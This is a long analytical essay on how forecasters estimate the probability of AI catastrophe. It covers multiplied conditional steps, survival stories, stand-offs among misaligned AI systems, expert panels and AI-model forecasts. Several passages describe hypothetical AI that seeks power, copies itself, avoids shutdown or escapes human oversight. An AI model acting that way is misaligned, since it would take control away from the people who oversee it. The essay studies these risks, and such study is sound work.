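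A reader of that dialogue points out that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is true even when people misuse it. They go wrong when they treat optional steps as required, or judge a later step without imagining how different the world would be after the earlier ones. Using fewer steps doesn't prevent these mistakes. Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He warns that a short list can hide how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true.

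### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive for the next few thousand years and find four main possibilities. Doom happens only if all four fail. They define doom as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count AI that holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

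The calculation works like a series of coin tosses in which humanity needs one head. If the first coin comes up tails, we toss the second, and so on. The coins can be biased, and the probability for each one assumes that all earlier coins came up tails. Here is their example of an "alignment fan", who has most faith in AI having acceptable goals.

| Survival story | Chance it works if earlier ones fail | Chance that it and all earlier ones fail |
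|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so | 20% | 90% × 80% = 72% |
| Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us | 50% | 72% × 50% = 36% |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us | 40% | 36% × 60% = 21.6% |

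The alignment fan's p(doom) is 21.6%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who can only say that each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance ends up with anything from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.)

Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to explain how humanity would survive, not just criticize stories about its destruction. They think every survival story faces serious difficulties. Companies are putting a lot of talent and money into AI, a ban would need worldwide cooperation, powerful AI systems may compete with us for resources, and oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, to keep doom at 5% or below.

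This is a useful challenge, but the 5% is less reliable than it looks. The paper describes a "moderate optimist" who gives every story 50% and gets a p(doom) of 6.25%. Someone who knows nothing and splits each story evenly between "works" and "fails" would get the same result. That person would say 50% if asked about doom directly, and 1.6% if asked about six steps like Carlsmith's. The number of questions determines the answer, as the number of categories did in the psychology experiments.

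The survival method can also make doom look too unlikely, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. If alignment fails because companies are in too much of a hurry to test their systems properly, they will probably rush monitoring too. A forecaster who is hopeful about oversight, and doesn't revise that view after imagining that everything else has gone wrong, will give oversight too high a chance of working.

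### Many AI systems that keep each other in check

In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the bigger danger is in the other direction. If a list of survival stories leaves one out, the forecaster counts the futures in that story as doom. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with ours. None has plateaued, few are aligned, and people can't control them. Humanity survives anyway because any system that tried to take over would face others about as powerful. Dung compares this with our own situation, in which some people would happily destroy or enslave everyone else, but no individual can, and large groups find it hard to coordinate on it.

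Cappelen and colleagues mention a stand-off between misaligned AI systems, but treat it as an extreme case of oversight. They define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and in Dung's scenario people do neither. A forecaster who read that definition would probably not think of a stand-off when estimating the chance that oversight works.

How much the omission matters depends on how likely such a stand-off is to last. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) doubt that it would, because software is easy to copy and a slightly better system could use its lead to acquire more computing power and improve itself until it dominated the others. They also think a lasting balance of power among AI systems would leave people with little power and few resources. If they are right, some of Dung's survivors would have lost so much autonomy that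 Cappelen and colleagues would count their fate as doom.

Suppose the alignment fan accepts the stand-off as a fifth story and gives it a 25% chance of saving humanity if the other four fail. P(doom) then falls from 21.6% to 21.6% × 75% = 16.2%. Any story added at the end of the list lowers p(doom), because its probability comes entirely out of futures the forecaster had counted as doom.

Dung proposes using both methods. A list of routes to catastrophe will probably miss some, so it gives a lower bound on p(doom), and a list of survival stories will probably miss some too, so it gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

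That check is worth doing, but these are bounds only if the forecaster judges each item correctly. Someone who is too hopeful about oversight could get an "upper bound" that is below the true risk. The two lists must also concern the same event. We can't conclude that p(doom) lies between Carlsmith's 5% and the alignment fan's 21.6%, because Carlsmith's number covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, while the survival stories cover several thousand years and include terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity.

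### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Cappelen and colleagues say that a forecaster could complete the list by adding "any other way humanity survives", and they see no obvious reason why this would vindicate the strong optimist. Dung objects that the list would be complete only in name. To estimate how likely a catch-all category is, we need some idea of what is in it, and this one contains exactly the possibilities we haven't thought of. Broadening the definition of oversight to include stand-offs has the same problem, because it doesn't change the estimate of someone who never thought of a stand-off. The fault-tree experiment suggests that such people will give the catch-all too little probability, since its participants left far too little for "all other problems".

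Philosophers call this condition unawareness. An unaware person has never considered a possibility, whereas an uncertain person has considered it but doesn't know whether it is true. The standard rule for learning covers only uncertainty, because it tells you how to revise your credences when you learn that something you had already considered is true.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the other case. Under their rule, when you think of a new possibility, you reduce the probabilities of all the old ones in proportion, so an old possibility that you thought was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

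Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that this isn't always right. In one example, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. The suggestion should make an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, because it gives an innocent explanation for what you saw.

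The two approaches can produce quite different p(doom)s. Suppose a forecaster puts doom at 20%, then hears about AI stand-offs for the first time and gives them 10%. Shrinking the existing probabilities in proportion lowers doom to 18%. But a stand-off happens in futures where powerful AI systems have bad goals and nobody can disable them, and the forecaster had assumed that such futures always end in doom, so all ten points should come out of doom, leaving 10%.

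People can suspect that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Carlsmith has a background sense that visions of the future as specific as his are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. A forecaster could look at how often earlier predictions about technology failed in this way and reserve, say, 20% of the probability for futures that nobody has described. But the forecaster couldn't tell from that record how many of those futures are good. If the forecaster gives doom a 10% chance in the other 80% of futures, the overall p(doom) could range from 8%, if none of the undescribed futures end in doom, to 28%, if all of them do.

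Making a list can still bring new possibilities to mind. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tool that divides the future by yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely and whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system. Every question has a "no" branch, so nothing can fall outside the map. While building it, the team noticed they had assumed dangerous AI would want to cause harm, and had given little thought to powerful, well-meaning AI making a terrible mistake. They now consider such a mistake significantly more likely than they did before.

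But a "no" branch covers many different futures, and people can judge it only by the ones they imagine. Readers also complained that some questions were irrelevant to their own estimates, and that others that mattered to them, such as whether current alignment techniques will keep working, were missing from the map.

### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

So far each step has had one probability. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow (2022) objects that people are very unsure of these numbers, and that a single total hides the effects of that uncertainty. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk about steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming AGI arrives. Ignoring the spread in their answers, Froolow calculated a risk of 18.7%.

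Froolow then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplying the answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a small chance that we live in a very dangerous one.

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, depending on facts about AI that we don't yet know. We consider the two values equally likely, and learning one step's value wouldn't change our estimates for the others. There are then eight equally likely possible worlds.

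| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of worlds out of eight | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, but half of the worlds have a risk below 1%. The most dangerous world contributes about nine of the 12.5 percentage points. A world is very dangerous only if every step has a high probability, because one improbable step is enough to make it fairly safe.

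None of this lowers p(doom). By the law of total probability, someone who doesn't know which of the eight worlds is ours should still say 12.5%, the product of three 50% probabilities. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is so much lower than 18.7% mainly because it is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. Very low values pull this average down a long way, so in the eight-world example it gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%.

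A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* defends the geometric mean as a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though the philosopher Toby Ord and others have disputed this. The geometric mean is the wrong average for one person who is unsure which world they live in. If the spread in the survey is only disagreement between 42 people, it is not clear why we should treat it as a range of possible worlds, half of them nearly safe.

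Froolow's result also depends on treating the steps as independent. In the three-step example, one underlying fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, could instead make every step 90% likely or every step 10% likely. If those two cases are equally likely, each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the risk is 72.9% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. The average is 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that independent steps would give.

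The extra risk arises because each step is more likely if the earlier ones have happened. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, we are probably in the dangerous kind of world, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The chance of all three is 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%. A forecaster who still gave the later steps 50% would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to Silver.

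Links between steps can also reduce the risk. Froolow gives the example of simulating human brains, which might make AGI both more likely to exist and easier to align. He admits that his method breaks down when steps are linked in either direction, and the sampling makes this worse. A respondent who thinks AI is hard to align may also think it is hard to stop, but the artificial forecasts take those two answers from different people. Multiplying each respondent's own answers before comparing the results would keep the links.

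## How much does the number depend on the speed of AI progress?

Faster AI progress could make every step to catastrophe more likely, since it leaves less time to test AI systems, regulate them or learn to control them. LEAP, the survey panel behind the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about this in its ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

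The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the event as a global catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. A decline that killed as many people over half a century probably wouldn't count. Panelists forecast this event assuming slow AI progress by 2030, and again assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median expert's answers, along with the overall forecasts, which were made without assuming a speed.

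| Deadline | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030, although the gap by 2030 is less than one percentage point. I wouldn't read much into the exact ratio. People tend to round small probabilities to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and the four conditional medians for 2050 and 2100 are exactly those numbers. Someone who thought the risk was 1.4% with slow progress and 4% with rapid progress, a ratio of less than three, might well write 1% and 5%.

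Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress would give policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would get big enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into acting before a larger one happened. The panel thinks a smaller disaster is likely, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

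The speed of AI progress makes less difference to forecasts of more ordinary harms. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of about half. Speed also seems to make little difference to the risk of catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. With rapid progress, the experts' medians for 2100 were 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one from AI, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. The overall medians, 10% and 5%, leave the same amount. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but it gives no sign that experts expect fast AI progress to protect us much from natural pandemics or nuclear war.

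### How much of the total comes from rapid progress

To calculate the total risk from the conditional risks, we need a probability for each scenario. LEAP's predicted vote shares from 2025 won't do, but in February 2026 the panel answered a better question. Panelists gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes if a panel of experts chose, at the end of 2030, the one that best matched the world. The question came from a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI will do to the economy.

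The median probabilities from 231 experts on LEAP were 23.7% for slow progress, 50.2% for moderate and 20% for rapid. Each person's three answers should add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 93.9%, so I scaled them up proportionally to total 100%. The law of total probability then gives the following for 2050.

| Scenario | Weight | Risk by 2050 | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25.2% | 1% | 0.25 points |
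| Moderate | 53.5% | 1.3% (inferred) | 0.68 points |
| Rapid | 21.3% | 5% | 1.07 points |
| Total | 100% | | 2% |

The institute's summary doesn't include a risk figure for moderate progress, so I chose 1.3% to make the total 2%. The rapid scenario has about a fifth of the probability but accounts for 1.07 of the 2 percentage points, a little over half of the risk. By the same calculation, its share of the risk is 71% for 2030 and 43% for 2100.

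We can also use the table to see how the total would change if the experts changed their minds about speed. If the risk in each scenario stays the same, and slow and moderate progress keep their relative weights, then

P(catastrophe by 2050) ≈ 1.2% + 3.8% × P(rapid).

The forecast would be 1.2% for someone who ruled out rapid progress and 5% for someone certain of it. Karger and colleagues asked a different group of experts the same question between October 2025 and February 2026, and the median probability of rapid progress was 10%, half of LEAP's figure. Using that group's weights lowers the total only from 2% to 1.6%.

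The speed of progress therefore matters, but someone who accepts these conditional risks can't reach a probability above 5%, whatever speed they expect. Anyone who puts the probability of this kind of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 25% must think AI is much more dangerous than LEAP's median expert does at the same speed of progress.

### Why the medians may not fit together

The table uses the panel's median answers as if a single forecaster held them all, though perhaps no one does. As with the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's steps, a group's medians don't necessarily combine the way one coherent person's probabilities do.

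Multiplying experts' average answers can give a different result from averaging their totals. Suppose two experts both think AI is dangerous only if progress is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 35% chance and puts the risk in that case at 9%, for a total risk of 3.15%. The other gives rapid progress a 5% chance and puts the risk at 1%, for a total of 0.05%. Their totals average 1.6%, but multiplying their average answers gives 20% × 5% = 1%. This is over a third lower because the expert who thinks rapid progress is more likely also thinks it is more dangerous.

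The calculation for 2100 shows signs of this problem. To produce the overall 5%, the risk under moderate progress would have to be 4.4%, more than three times its inferred value for 2050, while the risks under slow and rapid progress only double. It is hard to think of a reason experts would believe that, so the medians probably don't combine properly.

The solution is to do the calculation for each respondent and then take the median. The institute did this when it calculated how much of each person's total catastrophic risk came from AI. The median share among experts was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

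The scenario weights are also about three months older than the risks, and opinion was changing. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as they had nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and about three quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. But the panel seems to have been underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

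The weight on rapid progress can rise only so far before the figures contradict each other. If moderate progress is at least as risky as slow progress, a coherent person who puts the risk at 5% under rapid progress, 1% under slow progress and 2% overall can't give rapid progress more than a 25% chance, because 25% × 5% + 75% × 1% is already 2%. The February weight of 21% is a little below that limit. If the experts had moved to 30% by June, the figures in the table would be inconsistent.

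### AI models on the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, is a second source of evidence on how speed affects the risk. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, with at most one model from each family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits new probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

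The questions cover periods from the next six months to the rest of the century. Besides catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, the models forecast human disempowerment and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. Economic damage can meet some thresholds instead of deaths. For example, $220 billion of damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths.

The four models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6% at launch. Opus 5's figure was the lowest, at 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was the highest, at 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models' figures must average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the figures are therefore roughly similar, and Opus 5's is the outlier. The mean of all four is 5.25%.

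Agreement among AI models is not very strong evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and may have picked up the same published estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models. Their average estimate was 10.2%, and nine tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Estimates from the newer half of the models varied less than those from the older half, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5, but were not higher.

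AIRO's 6% for 2050 is higher than the 5% that LEAP's experts gave for a world of rapid progress. The two forecasts are for nearly the same event, so different forecasts of AI's speed can't explain the whole gap. The models' forecasts must also reflect a higher risk from AI at a given speed, or a higher risk at speeds the scenarios don't describe.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of progress directly by having the models forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead. Their median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the probability of the catastrophe again, assuming that the score would land at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The institute reports that the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would take the median forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

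If the models are coherent, disappointing scores must lower their forecasts enough to offset the increase from high scores. Suppose the 75th percentile is typical of the top half of possible scores, so that a top-half score implies 1.42 times the overall risk. A bottom-half score would then have to imply 0.58 times the overall risk, since the two must average to 1. The risk after a top-half score would therefore be about 2.4 times the risk after a bottom-half score.

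LEAP's experts look much more sensitive to speed, putting the risk by 2030 at more than three times their overall figure if progress is rapid, but they were imagining a far bigger change. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at most things by 2030, while AIRO's condition is a benchmark score next March that is somewhat better than expected.

### Would slowing AI down lower the risk?

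P(catastrophe | rapid) is the probability of catastrophe among the futures in which progress turns out to be rapid, and those futures may differ from the others in many ways besides speed. The fivefold difference between the forecasts therefore doesn't imply that moving the world from rapid to slow progress would cut the risk from 5% to 1%.

For example, suppose the danger comes entirely from governments racing each other to deploy AI weapons. A race makes rapid progress likely, because governments spend heavily on AI, but the speed itself does no harm. A set of 1,000 equally likely futures might then divide as follows.

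| | Race | No race |
|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | 200 | 800 |
| Futures with rapid progress | 160 | 40 |
| Risk of catastrophe, at any speed | 6% | 0.75% |

Progress is rapid in 200 futures, and 160 of those have a race. The expected number of catastrophes among them is 160 × 6% + 40 × 0.75% = 9.9, a risk of about 5%. In the 800 futures without rapid progress, it is 40 × 6% + 760 × 0.75% = 8.1, a risk of about 1%. These match LEAP's conditional risks for 2050, even though speed itself has no effect in this example. A chip shortage that slowed everyone down but left the race going would leave the overall risk at 1.8%. A treaty that ended the race would cut it to 0.75%, even if progress stayed rapid.

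The error can also be in the opposite direction. If companies go fast only when their safety tests have gone well, then most futures with rapid progress are ones where AI turned out to be easy to control. Forcing the same pace in the other futures could carry a risk far higher than 5%.

The institute claims only that its scenario questions help it to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". In economics, partial identification means narrowing an effect down to a range. Progress is rapid anyway in 21.3% of futures, and the 5% risk in those futures contributes 1.07 percentage points. We don't know how the other 78.7% would have gone if somebody had sped up progress. Without further assumptions, the risk if progress were made rapid in every future could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if all of those other futures were safe, to about 80%, if none were.

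Not all of that range is plausible, because we know something about how speed could cause harm. The panelists' own explanation, that society would have less time to adapt, is a plausible causal one. Some of them probably answered the causal question without noticing that LEAP had asked a different one. I suspect a good part of the fivefold gap reflects a real effect of speed, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

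Between 2050 and 2100, the experts' estimate of the risk rises by 5 percentage points in the rapid scenario but only 1 point in the slow one. The scenarios describe only what AI can do by 2030, so a slow world has another seventy years to build the same systems. If slow progress simply postponed the danger, the slow world's risk should have started to catch up by 2100. The experts may think that a slower start leaves humanity permanently better prepared. Or they may take slow progress as evidence that very powerful AI is hard to build, in which case the slow world is safer for a technological reason that no policy can change.

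AIRO's factor of 1.42 is even less useful for guiding policy, because a benchmark score is only an indicator of progress. A company could lower the score by keeping its best model private, without making anyone safer.

Policy questions need forecasts that specify who slows AI down and how. AIRO's launch paper comes closer to this with some preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, but these can mislead too. Governments are more likely to pass strict laws if AI has already frightened them, so the futures with strict laws might look more dangerous even if the laws work. This worry is plausible, since LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU restricts the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem in their economic survey by asking directly how much each of six policies would change growth and employment.

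Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down would also have to consider the benefits rapid progress might bring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap opens steadily from 2030, rapid progress saves about 12 million lives by 2050. But a 4 percentage point increase in the risk that more than 800 million people die amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths. The three diseases are only a small part of the benefits, however. The experts also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow, and a similar gain across the world would outweigh the 32 million deaths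 many times over.

These calculations assume that faster AI progress causes the benefits as well as the risks. Many panelists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep the death toll high.

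## Why do forecasters disagree, and do scenarios explain it?

LEAP's median forecasts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. Published forecasts vary far more than that, so forecasters must also disagree about how dangerous AI is at any given speed. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried several times to find out why they disagree, first by having them argue with each other.

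### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made others more accurate. The table gives their median probabilities for the period up to 2100.

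| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe from any cause was about twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction from AI was nearly eight times as high. Some of this gap probably has little to do with AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks to engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests a general difference in how readily people expect disaster. Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

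Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, although the organisers paid people for being persuasive. The format may be partly to blame. Participants communicated mostly through written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out.

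### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Its project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a question investigate it together. Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI risk, recruited through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement.

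The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant began with 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the people who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

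The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

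It is hard for any single question to do much better. A coherent person's probability today is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after hearing the answer. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% thinks the test is equally likely to find the danger or not, and would move to 30% if it did and 10% if it didn't. On average, they expect to stay at 20%. But if a sceptic is right that the test has only a 10% chance of finding the danger, the concerned forecaster will on average end up at 10% × 30% + 90% × 10% = 12%. So we should expect a question to narrow the gap only if at least one side is wrong about how it will turn out. The two sides don't differ much in how they expect such questions to turn out. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions.

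Their forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group's median for at least one of these happening was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Since the question changed both the deadline and the event, we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap.

Differences over timing clearly mattered, though. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the groups agreed about when AI would become powerful. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics.

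How much of a disagreement scenarios explain depends on which scenarios we choose. Suppose we treat this kind of powerful AI as a scenario, and assume that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe without it. Dividing each group's p(doom) by its probability for the scenario gives a conditional risk of about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 90% probability for the scenario, its p(doom) would go from 20% to 20.5%, so the scenario explains none of the disagreement. A scenario in which AI displaces humans before 2100 would probably explain much of it, because the concerned group expects that to happen and the sceptics mostly don't.

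The disagreement about dates came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the institute's summary argued that such an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people selected for predicting well. Another reader replied that anyone who expects a break with history has to argue from theory, since there are no past cases to count. That explains why the concerned group relies on theory, but the lack of past cases doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

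Social influence may also matter. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

### What each side wants to know

Sceptics who aren't persuaded by theory might be persuaded by events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

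The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Questions about shocking but extremely unlikely events score low. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
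| Does AI in some country shut many people out of their money, movement or vote by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Does AI seek power by 2050, so that developers have to try to disable it? | 1.59% |
| Does AI pass a well-known Turing test bet? | 0.27% |
| Does machine intelligence reach parity with humans? | 0.14% |

The last two questions come from popular forecasting websites, where many people had already answered them. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The superforecasters evidently didn't think reaching human-level intelligence would tell them much about extinction. They cared more about whether AI had done real harm, while the experts also wanted to know whether researchers had succeeded in aligning it. These results are tentative because most questions had only eight raters. The study also can't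 separate the effect of expertise from that of already being worried, since every expert was worried and every superforecaster was fairly sceptical.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and professionals how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers tended to cluster. People who expected AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, a combination Field calls the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

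People could hold either of these beliefs about what AI is like and still expect the same rate of progress. But the survey also found some disagreement about progress. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on whether existing methods can produce AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, while academics averaged 2.40.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might help, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the dangers, so the correlation doesn't show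 that reading makes people worry. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their minds. Field's sample is also small and may be unusual, as only 10% of those invited took part and most of the few safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

### Speed or effects?

Unlike these studies, the survey by Karger and colleagues, which supplied some of the scenario weights above, measured how much of forecasters' disagreement about the American economy is about the speed of AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If that were true, people told to assume the same speed should give similar forecasts.

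After the researchers removed people who didn't meet their criteria, the main survey had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming each scenario.

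On average, the economists assigned a probability of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. Their median forecast for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress is rapid. They expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% if progress is rapid. So they expected even AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 to change the economy only about as much as some past events have. Many pointed to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

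Karger and colleagues compared the sources of disagreement using variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which measures how spread out a set of possible values is. Its square root is the standard deviation. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth and combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not rapid |
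|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both forecasters are also uncertain within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't. We can combine their views by picking one of them at random and drawing a growth rate from that person's forecast. The combined chance of rapid progress is 25%.

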